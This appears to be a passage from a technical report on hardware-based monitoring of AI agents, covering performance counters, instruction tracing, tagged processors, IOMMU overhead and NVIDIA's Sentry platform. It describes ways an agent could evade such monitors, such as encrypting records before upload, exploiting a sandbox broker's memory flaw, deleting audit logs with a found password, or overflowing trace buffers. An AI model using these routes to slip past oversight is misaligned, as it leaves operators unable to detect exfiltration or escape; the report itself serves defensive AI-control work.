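*Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) argued that published results were too optimistic. Researchers usually run each program several times and record the counter readings from each run. If some of a program's recordings go into the training data and others into the test data, a classifier can do well just by recognizing the program. An operator with a copy of the malware could recognize it more easily from its hash.

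Zhou and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless Windows programs 32 times each, reading six counters up to a thousand times a second. They used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and divided it in two ways. One division mixed all the recordings, so the same program could appear on both sides. The other kept each program's recordings together. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier detects):

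F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Classifier | Single test, recordings mixed | Single test, programs kept apart | Average of 1,000 repeats, mixed | Average of 1,000 repeats, kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
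| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

In the single test, keeping the training and test programs separate lowered the random forest's score by about 3.5 points and the neural network's by 43. The abstract gives these figures, but the repeated tests support a milder conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues reshuffled the data 1,000 times, the average scores hardly differed between the two ways of dividing it. Scores varied more when the programs were separate, but the neural network's 35.7% in the single test was still far below its usual range.

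Mixing the recordings therefore explains less of the earlier success than the abstract suggests. The bigger problem is that the detectors made many mistakes whichever way the data was divided. The random forest's precision and recall in the stricter single test imply that it flagged about 14.5% of the harmless recordings. At that rate, it would flag about 190 of the 1,323 executable files in a standard Windows 7 installation.

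Even the stricter test may have been too easy. Programs from the same malware family could still appear in both the training and test sets. The harmless programs also had internet access, while the malware did not, and a classifier might have learned that difference. Zhou and colleagues do not believe this difference affected the readings.

They list Demme's study among those that mixed recordings, but Demme and colleagues describe a different procedure. It reused the same malware, in separate runs, only for families with a single variant. About half of the 37 families in the results had a single variant, including six of the seven for which the detector flagged every thread, so the criticism does apply to most of the perfect scores.

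Zhou and colleagues added ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment for the key, to the text editor Notepad++. The ransomware encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers correctly flagged none of the recordings of the altered editor, and the sixth, AdaBoost, did little better than chance. The encryption added too little work to stand out from the editor's normal activity.

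Zhou and colleagues also raise an objection that better classifiers would not overcome. A user encrypting private files and a criminal encrypting someone else's may run the same encryption code. They differ in who holds the key, which no counter measures, so this is another case where an allowed and a forbidden action produce the same hardware events.

### Errors in the counts

The readings themselves can also be wrong. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that relied on counters. Only four acknowledged that identical runs can give different counts, and none corrected for it.

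Das and colleagues tested three generations of Intel processors with small programs whose correct counts they knew. One program used a repeating instruction to store data a million times. The counters recorded 253 instructions and 246 branches, although the program contained no branches. The recorded branches came from page faults, each of which added one to both counts.

A core's counters keep running when the kernel switches to a different program, which is another source of error. Monitoring software has to save and restore the readings at every switch, and several well-known detectors did not. One malware sample went through 11,735 switches in a minute, and Das and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the data collected on it was incomplete or included events from other programs.

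In a test on 313 malware samples, handling the switches properly raised the average F1 score for separating malware from harmless programs only from 87% to 89%. But when the classifier had to name the malware family, the score for one family rose by 32 points.

They also tested a counter-based detector for return-oriented programming. In this attack, an intruder who can overwrite a program's memory chains together short fragments of the program's existing code, each ending in a return instruction. Processors predict where each return will go, but they mispredict most of the returns in such a chain. The detector raised an alert when six mispredicted returns occurred within 18 instructions. It gave 79 correct alerts and 2,019 false ones.

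Das and colleagues then showed how an attacker could evade the detector. They added steps to the chain to cause page faults, which inflated the instruction count until it no longer matched the rule. They concluded that counters are too fragile to be the only source of evidence for such detectors.

*CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) still describes counter data as hard to interpret, because manufacturers define events vaguely and a processor has only a few counters. When software needs to measure more events than there are counters, the events take turns using them, and the software estimates the counts it missed.

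### Newer detectors

*A Cautionary Tale* (2021), a follow-up by Zhou's group, reports that many researchers had begun to avoid the shortcomings it criticized. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) compares 144 detector designs on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 harmless samples. The researchers used 70% of the samples for training but do not say whether they kept each program's samples together, so readers cannot easily confirm that the study avoided these shortcomings.

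Their neural network was 82.3% accurate with 16 counters and 76.6% accurate with two. Because a processor can read only a few counters at once, collecting all 16 means running the program several times. Researchers can rerun a malware sample, but a monitor can measure an agent's action, such as an upload, only once.

*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) combines counters and instruction traces. The system first inspects a program's file. If the file looks suspicious, the system runs the program and traces it with Intel Processor Trace for half a second, then switches to counters, which add less overhead. It returns to tracing when the risk estimated from the counters is high or rising sharply, or when the classifier's confidence is low.

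They tested the parts separately on ransomware disguised by methods such as adding useless instructions or pausing between steps:

| Method | Accuracy on disguised samples |
|---|---|
| Counters only | 70.8% |
| Instruction traces only | 89.6% |
| Counters, with traces when needed | 88.3% |

The original test set contained 385 ransomware samples and 133 harmless ones, so a detector that labeled everything ransomware would have been right 74.3% of the time. If the disguised set had a similar mix, counters alone did worse than such a detector would have. Traces helped a great deal, and the combined method kept most of the benefit without tracing all the time. Its speed is less certain because the paper gives the average detection time as 2.8 seconds in one place and about 4.2 seconds in another.

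The evidence that counters can detect other attacks is also weak. *SoK: Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* (Kosasih, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed detectors for attacks that steal data by measuring its effect on a shared cache, and found that most of the promising results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use. Counter-based detection has nevertheless reached ordinary PCs through products such as Intel's Threat Detection Technology.

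Building the classifier into the chip would keep it out of the kernel's reach, but a faulty circuit could then go unnoticed. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in such classifiers. A single fault in one decision tree cut the share of malware it detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. (The test included training data, so neither figure predicts performance on new malware.) An operator would notice only a drop in alarms, which could also mean there were fewer attacks.

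### The number of false alarms

Even a detector with a very low error rate can overwhelm its operator, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose a monitor classifies one sample every 10 milliseconds on each processor core. In a day, it classifies

100 per second × 86,400 seconds = 8,640,000 samples per core.

If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless samples, it raises 8,640 false alarms per core per day. A 64-core server would produce about 553,000.

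Suppose an agent carries out one attack lasting 10 seconds, or 1,000 samples, and the detector flags 90% of them. That core produces 900 correct alarms and about 8,639 false ones, so only 9.4% of its alarms are correct. If the attack lasts a tenth of a second, the core produces nine correct alarms and about 8,640 false ones. To average one false alarm per core per day, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 8.6 million.

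This happened in a second experiment on the return-oriented programming detector. Das and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of only 0.007%, but the detector missed four-fifths of its opportunities to catch the attack.

An operator can reduce the number of alarms by waiting for several suspicious samples in a row. But errors on a computer are rarely independent. A compiler that resembles malware for one sample will probably resemble it for the next thousand. Three errors in a row will therefore probably occur more often than independent errors would, which is about once every 116 days per core (a probability of 0.001³). Waiting for three samples would also miss any attack shorter than 30 milliseconds.

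A detector that classifies whole programs makes fewer decisions than one that classifies short samples, but an agent can start a lot of programs. If an agent ran 5,000 harmless programs in a day and the detector wrongly flagged 3% of them, the operator would have 150 false alarms to investigate.

Making each false alarm less disruptive also helps. Aboelmagd and colleagues use an uncertain counter reading to start a more detailed trace, so most mistakes use some processor time but need no human attention. *EVAX* (2026) uses alarms to switch on protections against attacks such as Spectre, which exploit work that a processor does in advance on a guess. Leaving one such protection on all the time reduced performance by 27%, while switching it on only after an alarm reduced it by 1.26%. A false alarm then slows the machine briefly. This works for protections that do no harm when they are unnecessary,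 but cutting an agent's network connection by mistake could ruin hours of work.

### Checking branches against permitted paths

A monitor with an instruction trace can also use control-flow integrity, which compares the path a program took with the paths its code allows and needs no examples of malware.

Before the program runs, a tool divides its code into blocks, sequences of instructions that normally run from beginning to end, and lists the permitted jumps between them. Sachenbacher and colleagues describe the result as a graph in which *V* is the set of blocks and *E* is the set of permitted jumps. A decoder then reconstructs the program's actual path from the hardware trace as a sequence of blocks *v*₀, *v*₁, … *v*ₙ. The path passes the check if every jump is in the graph:

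(*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ₊₁) is in *E* for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The trace can come from Intel Processor Trace or from CoreSight, Arm's equivalent. Sachenbacher and colleagues cite an earlier design in which a checking circuit on an Arm chip took its input from CoreSight. That arrangement suits independent monitoring better than a memory buffer managed by the kernel.

Most of the checking concerns indirect branches and returns. A simple graph is too permissive for returns, because if two parts of a program call the same function, the graph allows the function to return to either. A shadow stack keeps a separate list of calls in progress, so the checker can require each function to return to the place that called it. A return-oriented programming attack breaks this rule almost immediately, since its returns do not match any earlier calls. For this attack, a path check is much more precise than counting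 mispredictions.

Sachenbacher and colleagues give the example of a login service that should create a session for an ordinary user only after checking a password and a second proof of identity. An intruder injects code that changes the service's memory and suppresses its software log. The altered log looks like the result of a harmless maintenance problem, but the hardware trace includes the injected code, which is not on any permitted path. A monitor with both records could detect both the break-in and the falsified log.

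This is a worked example, not an experiment, and it assumes the hardware trace is accurate. A compromised kernel can switch tracing off, so the monitor should treat a gap in the trace as an alarm. The monitor also needs an updated graph after every software update.

An attacker may also be able to cause harm without leaving the permitted paths, which Sachenbacher and colleagues call control-flow bending. For example, if a flaw lets an intruder overwrite the value that records whether the password was correct, the service opens a new session in the normal way and every jump passes the check.

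*HPCCFA* (2026) uses counters for a simpler version of the same idea. It counts only events whose totals depend on the code alone, such as completed instructions and branches taken, and ignores variable ones such as cache misses. A verifier can calculate the correct totals for a block of code in advance and compare them with the readings. This avoids the guesswork of a malware classifier, but it can't distinguish two paths with equal totals. The page-fault errors that Das and colleagues measured also affect the instruction and branch counts, so the verifier would have to correct or avoid those errors.

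### Checking a rule at every instruction

A trace checker detects a forbidden jump after it has happened, but a processor can check each instruction as it runs by using tags, which are small labels attached to data. The hardware looks up a rule for each instruction based on its type and the tags on its inputs. The rule either blocks the instruction or determines the tag on its result. PUMP (Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing), a research design from 2015, lets software define the tags and rules.

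A simple set of rules can protect function returns. When a program calls a function, the processor tags the saved return address. Any ordinary write to that location removes the tag, and a return instruction works only if the tag is present. If an intruder overwrites the address to start a return-oriented programming attack, the first return fails.

Tags could also help distinguish the two encrypted 2 MiB uploads described earlier, one of build logs and one of customer records. Suppose the processor tags the customer records as confidential when the agent reads them, and gives the same tag to anything calculated from them. The tag then stays with the data through copying, compression and encryption, and a rule can stop the tagged result from entering the network card's queue. The build logs have no such tag, so their upload can continue.

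In practice, the tag is easy to lose. If the agent writes the records to a disk that does not store tags, the records have no tag when the agent reads them back. An AI agent sends much of what it reads to a model on another computer. If the model returns a summary of the customer records, the summary arrives as new, untagged text. The operator could apply the confidential tag to everything the model returns, but the agent would then be unable to send anything.

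Programs can also copy information without copying the data itself. A program might test one secret bit and write a 1 if the bit is 1 and a 0 otherwise. The 1 and 0 are constants in the program, so they have no confidential tag, but the output reveals the secret. Stricter rules can tag everything written after such a test, which prevents more leaks but also blocks more harmless output, as Schneider's analysis of information flow would suggest.

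Dover Microsystems sells a system of this kind, called CoreGuard, for manufacturers to build into their chips. It checks each instruction against programmable rules, blocks violations and alerts the rest of the system. According to The Next Web's *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, CoreGuard grew out of a $100 million program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Dover became an independent company in 2017, and the chipmaker NXP announced in 2018 that it had engaged Dover to bring CoreGuard to future embedded platforms.

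Dover's founder, Jothy Rosenberg, told The Next Web that CoreGuard keeps up with the processor. The article relies largely on Rosenberg and gives no measurements of speed, chip area or power use. Rosenberg also says that hardware cannot be manipulated the way software can. That may be true of the checking circuit, but the rules are programmable, so security also depends on who can change them and whether they are correct. An operator would need processors with CoreGuard built in, whereas counters and instruction tracing are available on many existing servers.

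### Valid branches with a harmful purpose

Most of these methods are designed to detect programs that are malicious or that an intruder has forced off their normal execution path, but an agent can do harm with legitimate programs that work as intended.

An agent might write a short Python script that uploads a file to a server. The processor runs the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data and jumps to the part of its own code that carries out each operation. A script that uploads build.log and one that uploads customers.csv can use the same operations in the same order. In both cases the interpreter makes only permitted jumps, and a branch trace does not contain the file names because they are data.

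A shell works in much the same way. When the agent enters a command to copy a file, the shell and the copying program follow valid paths whichever file the agent chooses. A checker could keep a graph of the commands an agent may use, but the operating system or a supervisor such as Airlock's has better information for enforcing such a policy about commands.

The counter-based classifiers of Demme and colleagues relied on variants of the same malware doing the same work. An agent can write a new program for each task, so there may be no family for a classifier to learn. Harmless work by an agent can also resemble an attack. In *OpenRansom*, Sahu, Cathis and colleagues (2026) studied 18 ransomware families and built a program that imitates them. The program searches for valuable files and encrypts them, and can also compress them and copy them to cloud storage. An agent asked to make an encrypted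 backup would do nearly the same, perhaps with the same tools.

Sahu and colleagues also ranked the counters by how much they helped a classifier recognize each stage. The number of completed instructions ranked first for all four stages. This count measures how much work the processor did, which is very weak evidence of whether anyone authorized that work.

A fair test for agents would use pairs of tasks with identical operations, one authorized and one not, as Ray did with tool calls. If the tasks differed only in the user's permission, counters and branch traces would have no difference to detect. They might be more useful if the forbidden task required unusual work, such as hours of heavy computation during a job that should take minutes.

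### Attacks on the kernel and the sandbox

These methods are more promising when an agent attacks the software that confines it. The kernel, the hypervisor and a sandbox's broker process are compiled programs whose code changes much less often than an agent's scripts. Engineers can list the permitted paths through that code in advance and monitor these programs instead of the Python interpreter.

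Suppose an agent finds a memory flaw in the broker that checks its network requests. The agent sends a malformed request that overwrites a return address and makes the broker open a connection without checking the policy. The agent's own script follows valid paths, but the broker's return does not match the call before it. A shadow stack would expose the attack, and tag rules could stop the return. In Moon's tests, the kernel monitor Kargos caught every attempt to run injected code in the kernel.

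Because traces take so long to decode, designers could have the broker wait for the checker before opening a connection, or hold back the machine's output as Sachenbacher and colleagues propose. Waiting only at important steps would delay the agent less than waiting at every branch.

A kernel is harder to check than a small broker because its code changes while it runs. It loads drivers, and Linux can compile small programs into kernel code on demand, so the list of permitted paths has to be updated to match. If the kernel itself supplies those updates, a compromised kernel could add malicious code to the list.

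Some escapes do not involve a forbidden jump. The broker's policy might mistakenly permit a dangerous address, or the agent might find an administrator's password in a configuration file. It could then log in with that password and delete the audit log using standard commands, and the kernel would run its normal code. If the agent had gained the same powers through a memory flaw, a path checker might have caught the break-in, but it would not flag the deletions that followed.

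## Measurements of what monitoring costs

Several of the monitors described above only slightly slowed the machines they watched. IMS added at most 3% to bus latency, BlueGuard's designers reported no slowdown on the host, and agent tasks took about 7% longer under Airlock. An operator would also have to pay for storing and analyzing records, controlling devices' access to memory, buying hardware and investigating alarms.

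### How much data a trace produces

Instruction tracing produces the most data. *EXIST* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the output of Intel Processor Trace while test programs ran for half a second on a server, using up to four cores. Single-threaded programs produced 60 to 75 MB, or 120 to 150 MB per second. A compression program that used all four cores produced 1,173 MB, or about 590 MB per second per core. A web server that left the cores partly idle produced 48 MB in total.

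The rate depends on what the program does as well as how busy it is. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, built a trace encoder, the circuit that compresses the record, for RISC-V processors. They ran four programs on the same core with the same settings. A simple loop needed 0.21 bits per instruction, while a program that followed pointers around memory needed 4.90. The data rate follows from:

bytes per second = bits per instruction × instructions per second ÷ 8

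The number of unpredictable indirect jumps explained the difference, but the number of conditional branches did not. Interpreters such as Python's make many indirect jumps, so tracing an agent's scripts could add a lot of overhead.

Suppose a 64-core server produces 100 MB per second per core, somewhat less than Wang's single-threaded programs did:

- 100 MB/s × 64 cores = 6.4 GB/s
- 6.4 GB/s × 86,400 seconds = about 553 TB per day

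Sending this data elsewhere would take 51 gigabits per second, a quarter of a 200-gigabit link. *Mint* (2024), a study of software tracing at the Chinese company Alibaba, assumes a storage price of $0.50 per GiB per month. At that price, storing one day's trace from one server for a month would cost about $257,000.

Decoding could require even more computing power. If it takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as collection, as the Linux manual suggests, an operator would need 100 to 1,000 similar servers to decode this server's data as fast as it is collected.

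### What filtering, sampling and short buffers miss

A processor can limit a trace to one process. In Weiss and Schulz's tests on Linux, a fixed-size buffer then held twice as much of the target program's execution. But a trace of the agent's own processes would miss anything the agent got another process to do, such as a scheduled job that runs as a system service.

On some Intel processors, software can leave out the packets for conditional branches. According to *perf-intel-pt(1)*, this makes the trace smaller, but a decoder can no longer reconstruct the program's path. A monitor that checks every branch against a list of permitted paths could not use such a trace.

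Sampling reduces overhead more. EXIST, a system by Wang and colleagues, typically traces a program for 0.1 to 2 seconds and discards further data once the buffer is full. In half-second tests, it recovered the execution path of single-threaded programs with about 90% accuracy, but only 62% for the compression program. Merging traces from several copies of the same service improved accuracy by up to 11%. Merging works for performance engineers because copies of a service do similar work, but an agent may carry out an attack only once, on one machine.

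If a monitor records for *w* seconds out of every *T*, its chance of capturing any part of an action that lasts *d* seconds, at an unrelated time, is:

*p* = (*w* + *d*) / *T*

Recording for half a second every minute gives a 1.3% chance of capturing part of an action that lasts 0.3 seconds.

A third method is to trace continuously into a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest data, and save the contents only after an alarm. *The Benefit of Hindsight* uses a similar approach to find rare faults in distributed software. It records everything locally but collects the data only when a symptom appears. At 100 MB per second per core, the memory required grows quickly:

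| Buffer per core | History it holds | Memory for 64 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 MiB (the Linux default for privileged users) | 42 milliseconds | 256 MiB |
| 128 MB | 1.3 seconds | 8.2 GB |
| 1 GB | 10 seconds | 64 GB |
| 6 GB | 1 minute | 384 GB |

The alarm has to arrive before the processor overwrites the evidence in the trace buffer. If a DPU flags an upload two seconds after the agent broke into the kernel, a 128 MB buffer will no longer contain the record of the break-in. An agent could also fill the buffer faster by running a program with many unpredictable jumps. Wang and colleagues allow only 0.5 to 1 GB per server for tracing because their servers have little unallocated memory.

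### How tracing slows programs

Tracing also takes processor time. With the standard Linux tool, one of Wang's test programs ran 6.1% slower on its own and 7.6% slower when it shared its cores with a second program. The second program, which was not being traced, slowed by 3.1%. On a shared server, monitoring one customer's agent could therefore slow other customers' work.

Much of this overhead came from reprogramming the tracing registers every time the kernel switched programs. EXIST turns tracing on once per core and leaves it on until the recording ends, which reduced the average slowdown to about 1%. Small delays can add up when services depend on one another. In a test under heavy load, slowing one service by about 2% increased the whole application's response time by more than 10%.

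### Why the IOMMU slows fast networks

The IOMMU delays a DMA request when the address is missing from its cache of recent translations, the IOTLB. Looking the address up in the page tables takes around 330 nanoseconds on some Intel processors. Researchers estimate that the cache on these processors has 64 entries, which would cover 256 KiB of memory with 4 KiB pages.

Releasing memory takes time too. When a network card has finished with a buffer, the kernel removes the mapping and clears the old translation from the cache. Otherwise the card could still access the buffer after the kernel had reused it. Clearing each translation immediately is slow, so Linux normally clears them in batches, which leaves the card with access for slightly too long. *rIOMMU* (Malka, Amit and colleagues, 2015) reported that IOMMU protection could reduce throughput by up to a factor of ten.

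Farshin and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking*, tested a server with a 200-gigabit link. Turning on the IOMMU reduced throughput by up to 20%, even though the processor was only about 60% busy. The bottleneck was the number of DMA transactions that can be in progress at once. If that number is *N* and each transaction carries *s* bytes, then:

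maximum throughput = *N* × *s* / (*T*(memory) + *T*(translation))

Suppose *N* is 64, *s* is 256 bytes, a memory access takes 600 nanoseconds and a cache miss adds 330:

| Requests that miss the cache | Average time | Maximum throughput |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 ns | 218 Gbps |
| One in ten | 633 ns | 207 Gbps |
| Half | 765 ns | 171 Gbps |
| All | 930 ns | 141 Gbps |

A few IOTLB misses would not slow a 200-gigabit link, because the system has some spare capacity. Throughput starts to fall beyond about one miss in six, a limit called the "IOTLB wall". Lost network packets make the problem worse by causing the kernel to reuse buffers in a more scattered order, which leads to more cache misses and then more lost packets.

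Larger pages help because each cached translation covers more memory. In *User Space Network Drivers* (2019), the IOMMU reduced performance on small packets by 62% with 4 KiB pages but had no effect with 2 MiB pages. Farshin and colleagues also eliminated the 20% loss by using 2 MiB pages. But a larger page can give a device access to more memory than it needs.

In *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) reduced the time each miss takes instead of focusing on reducing the number of misses. They report that this almost eliminated the overhead while keeping the strictest form of protection. It required small changes to the operating system and none to the hardware. This weakens the case for turning the IOMMU off to gain speed.

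Hardware changes can also reduce overhead. *sIOPMP* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that checks device requests against more than 1,000 memory regions. Network throughput with this circuit was 20–38% higher than with existing methods for trusted execution environments. In *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025), address translation increased the running time of test programs by 17.6% to 81.3% when memory was slow. Keeping the IOMMU's page tables in a shared processor cache reduced this increase to less than 2%.

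*Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) studies how devices on an embedded Arm chip interfere with one another when they share a translation cache. A monitoring card that reads the host's memory by DMA could slow the network card in the same way, even if it used none of the host's processor time.

### Chip area, DPUs and slow replacement

A monitor built into a processor takes up space on the chip. The smaller version of Weiss and Schulz's encoder was 14–15% as large as a core capable of running Linux, not counting the memory in either. But it was 102% as large as a simpler core without caches, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Weiss and Schulz list other encoders that were 1.05% to 9.2% as large as the hardware their designers compared them with. One of these increased power use by 3.41%. Many Intel servers already have tracing circuits, so using them requires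 no new chip.

A DPU adds a cost for each server. Prices and power draw vary by model, but suppose a DPU costs $2,000, lasts five years and draws 75 watts, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour:

- Purchase: $2,000 ÷ 5 = $400 per year
- Electricity: 0.075 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = about $66 per year

For 10,000 servers, this comes to about $4.7 million per year, not counting cooling and administration. If each server costs $20,000, a DPU bought only to save processor time would have to free more than a tenth of the server's capacity to pay for itself. An operator might still buy one because the host's kernel cannot alter the DPU's records.

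A server that already has a DPU for networking does not need a second one for monitoring, but monitoring then competes with the DPU's other work. *Observability Is Eating Your Cores* (2026) describes a monitor that runs on a similar card and reduces its workload by keeping compact summaries of the measurements.

New chip features also take years to reach every server. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba's clusters contain 28 million cores from seven generations of Intel processors, which is why they designed EXIST for existing hardware. If a new monitoring circuit took three years to design and manufacture, and an operator then replaced a fifth of its servers each year, equipping all of them would take eight years. The operator could protect agents sooner by running them only on the new machines.

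### Staff time, upkeep and other tenants

People have to investigate the alarms. In the earlier example, an agent ran 5,000 harmless programs each day and triggered 150 false alarms. At ten minutes each, these would take 25 hours to investigate, more than three full-time analysts could handle in a day.

Monitors also need maintenance when software changes. The operator has to update the maps of kernel data that memory introspection relies on and keep copies of all traced code for the decoder. The kernel's code changes as it runs, so the Linux manual recommends copying it under the same conditions as the recording. EXIST gets copies of Alibaba's programs from a central repository, but the repository would not contain a program that an agent has just compiled. The operator would have to save a copy of that program before the agent could delete it.

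Monitoring can also expose other customers' data. A DPU with access to all of a server's memory can read any tenant's unencrypted data, and a trace of a shared core covers every program that runs on it unless someone sets a filter.

Removing sensitive content protects privacy but also removes evidence. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published records of about 430,000 tool calls by 43 developers' coding agents. The records omit the text of messages and tool results to protect the developers, but include the lengths and times. An investigator with only these records could not tell whether an agent had uploaded build logs or customer data.

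Strict monitoring can also rule out useful features. Hypervisors originally prevented virtual machines from controlling devices directly, in order to protect and share the devices. *Protection Strategies for Direct Access to Virtualized I/O Devices* (Willmann, Rixner and Cox) examines how IOMMUs and software checks could make direct access safe and so reduce the overhead of virtual devices. A hypervisor that inspects every request in software, as Guillotine does, has to forbid direct access again. A DPU can inspect packets without forbidding direct access because the packets already pass through it.

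### Why blocking costs more than recording

A recorder can run alongside the program it monitors, and if it falls behind, it can drop some data and let the program continue. Weiss and Schulz's encoder marks such losses in the trace, so an analyst can see that data is missing. A blocker has to hold each action until it has checked whether to allow it, so the check adds to the time the action takes.

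To keep data moving during a check, the blocker needs somewhere to store it:

storage needed = data rate × delay

A 200-gigabit link carries 25 GB per second, so a 32 KiB buffer could absorb a delay of 1.3 microseconds. A 10-microsecond check would need 250 KB of storage, and a one-second check would need 25 GB.

The delay also depends on the number of checks. Copying 1 TB over this link takes 40 seconds. If the blocker checked every 4 KiB block for 10 microseconds, one at a time, the copy would take about 41 minutes. To keep up with the link, the blocker would have to run about 61 checks in parallel. Checking only the destination when the connection opened would add 10 microseconds in total, but the blocker would not inspect the data.

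### A latency budget for one tool call

An agent's tool call can tolerate much longer delays because the model takes seconds to produce it. The median times that Zhu and colleagues measured give a rough budget:

| Part of the call | Median time |
|---|---|
| The model generates its output, including the call | 5.7 s |
| Approval, startup and other overhead (Codex only) | 0.13 s |
| The tool runs | 0.3 s |
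| Sum | 6.13 s |

The sum of three medians is not the median of the whole, but it gives a sense of scale. An operator who accepts a 1% slowdown can spend about 61 milliseconds on checks:

| Check | Time | Share of the 6.13 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hardware rule | 10 µs | 0.00016% |
| More complex software check | 1 ms | 0.016% |
| Airlock's wait for its ledger | 259 ms | 4.2% |
| Decoding a full trace of the tool's 0.3 seconds | 30–300 s | About 490–4,900% |

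The first two times are assumptions. For comparison, *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to set up a sandbox for one piece of code.

The budget varies with the work. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71–98% of running time. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which also counted the time to start the agent and its container, put the model's share at 40–45%. It found that shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, while reading or editing a file took less than half a second. Web tools can take much longer. In *SPORK* (2026), the median call on a web-browsing benchmark took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

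Even within one tool call, microseconds can matter if the monitor checks every small operation. A command that builds a large program might open or read files a million times, so checks of 10 microseconds each would add 10 seconds. Checking the command once before it started would add almost nothing, but it would not cover what the build did after that.

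## Commercial systems: NVIDIA Sentry and processor telemetry in PCs

NVIDIA now markets hardware monitoring specifically for AI agents. On September 28, 2026, it announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell, the open-source runtime that confines an agent on the host's processor, with Sentry, monitoring software that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU. Almost everything published about Sentry comes from NVIDIA, so its performance figures are NVIDIA's own claims.

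NVIDIA gives five principles for the platform. Policies should be verifiable, enforcement should run out-of-band (on separate hardware that the agent cannot control), and the operator should control the agent's path to its model. An agent should get more authority as the operator can see more of its reasoning, and AI labs, businesses and hardware makers should share responsibility for safety.

An agent needs an answer from its model at every step, so a device on the connection between them can read their traffic and halt the agent by cutting the connection. Most of the monitors described so far do not control this connection.

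### OpenShell on the host

Suppose an agent has to summarize customer complaints and decides to upload 2 MiB of customer records to a stranger's server. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent's commands run on a server with the company's Vera processors, and its model runs on other machines.

OpenShell puts the agent in a sandbox that restricts which files and processes it can reach. According to NVIDIA, the agent's plugins, its tools and any other code the model directs run inside the same sandbox. If the agent starts subagents, each gets its own runtime with a limit on its permissions.

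In a post about the OpenShell design, NVIDIA (2026) also describes a policy prover, which has to prove that every request an agent's policy allows is within a limit chosen by the organization. Unlike a test, such a proof covers requests that nobody has tried yet. But it depends on the organization choosing the right limit. If the limit allows both reading customer records and uploading files to a storage service, a policy that permits both will pass, even though the agent could then upload the records.

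OpenShell's supervisor checks outgoing requests and controls access to any credentials they need. The supervisor and the sandbox are both software on the host, so an agent that took over the kernel could remove the sandbox's restrictions. Sentry is NVIDIA's safeguard against this.

### DOCA Tower reads the request

The request next reaches the BlueField-4, which in this design sits on the server's only path to the model. DOCA is NVIDIA's software platform for its DPUs, and DOCA Tower is the part of Sentry that inspects traffic. Tower is a transparent proxy, so the agent's software addresses its request to the model or the outside server as usual, and Tower intercepts it. Tower uses Envoy, an open-source proxy, according to *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026), the company's main description of the system.

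Most of an agent's traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Tower ends the encrypted connection on the DPU to read the request. Proxies normally do this by presenting a certificate that the operator has told the sending machine to trust and opening a second encrypted connection to the destination.

A rule or classifier with access to the unencrypted data could tell an upload of build logs from an upload of customer records, even though both can produce 8,192 PCIe packets. As with Airlock, the agent could get around this by encrypting the records before uploading them. An operator could block every upload that Tower cannot read, but this would also block encrypted backups.

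Tower checks each request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine. The rules can also cover the sender. For example, a rule might accept a request only if the agent's container (the package of software it runs in) has an approved hash, its processes are intact, and its components are on an approved list.

Sentry can also send the agent's communications to specialized AI models that look for drift in its behavior. These models can check each request inline, before it goes through, or out of band, without delaying it. Only inline checking can block the first harmful request.

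Tower inspects traffic in both directions, so it also receives the model's replies, which contain the agent's next commands. It could in principle reject an upload command before the agent's server ran it. A monitor in this position largely avoids the semantic gap because the command arrives as text, but the text may still reveal little. For example, if the agent writes a script in one step and runs it an hour later, the later command contains only the script's name.

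### DOCA Argus reads the host's memory

A rule about the sender is useful only if the sender can't falsify the facts. Tower gets these facts from DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory from the DPU by DMA, as BlueGuard does. In its account of DOCA security, NVIDIA describes how Argus works:

1. Argus identifies the version of the host's Linux kernel and selects a memory map for that version.
2. It uses the map to find particular kernel structures and reads only those parts of memory.
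3. It converts the raw data into lists of processes, threads, files and network connections.
4. It computes SHA-256 hashes of running programs and compares them with a list of what should be running. It also examines details such as each program's location and command-line arguments.
5. It reports its findings as events, which give context, or as alerts, which call for investigation or a response.

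A compromised kernel can falsify the structures that Argus reads, so NVIDIA's description of this memory as the "authoritative source of truth for system activity" is too strong.

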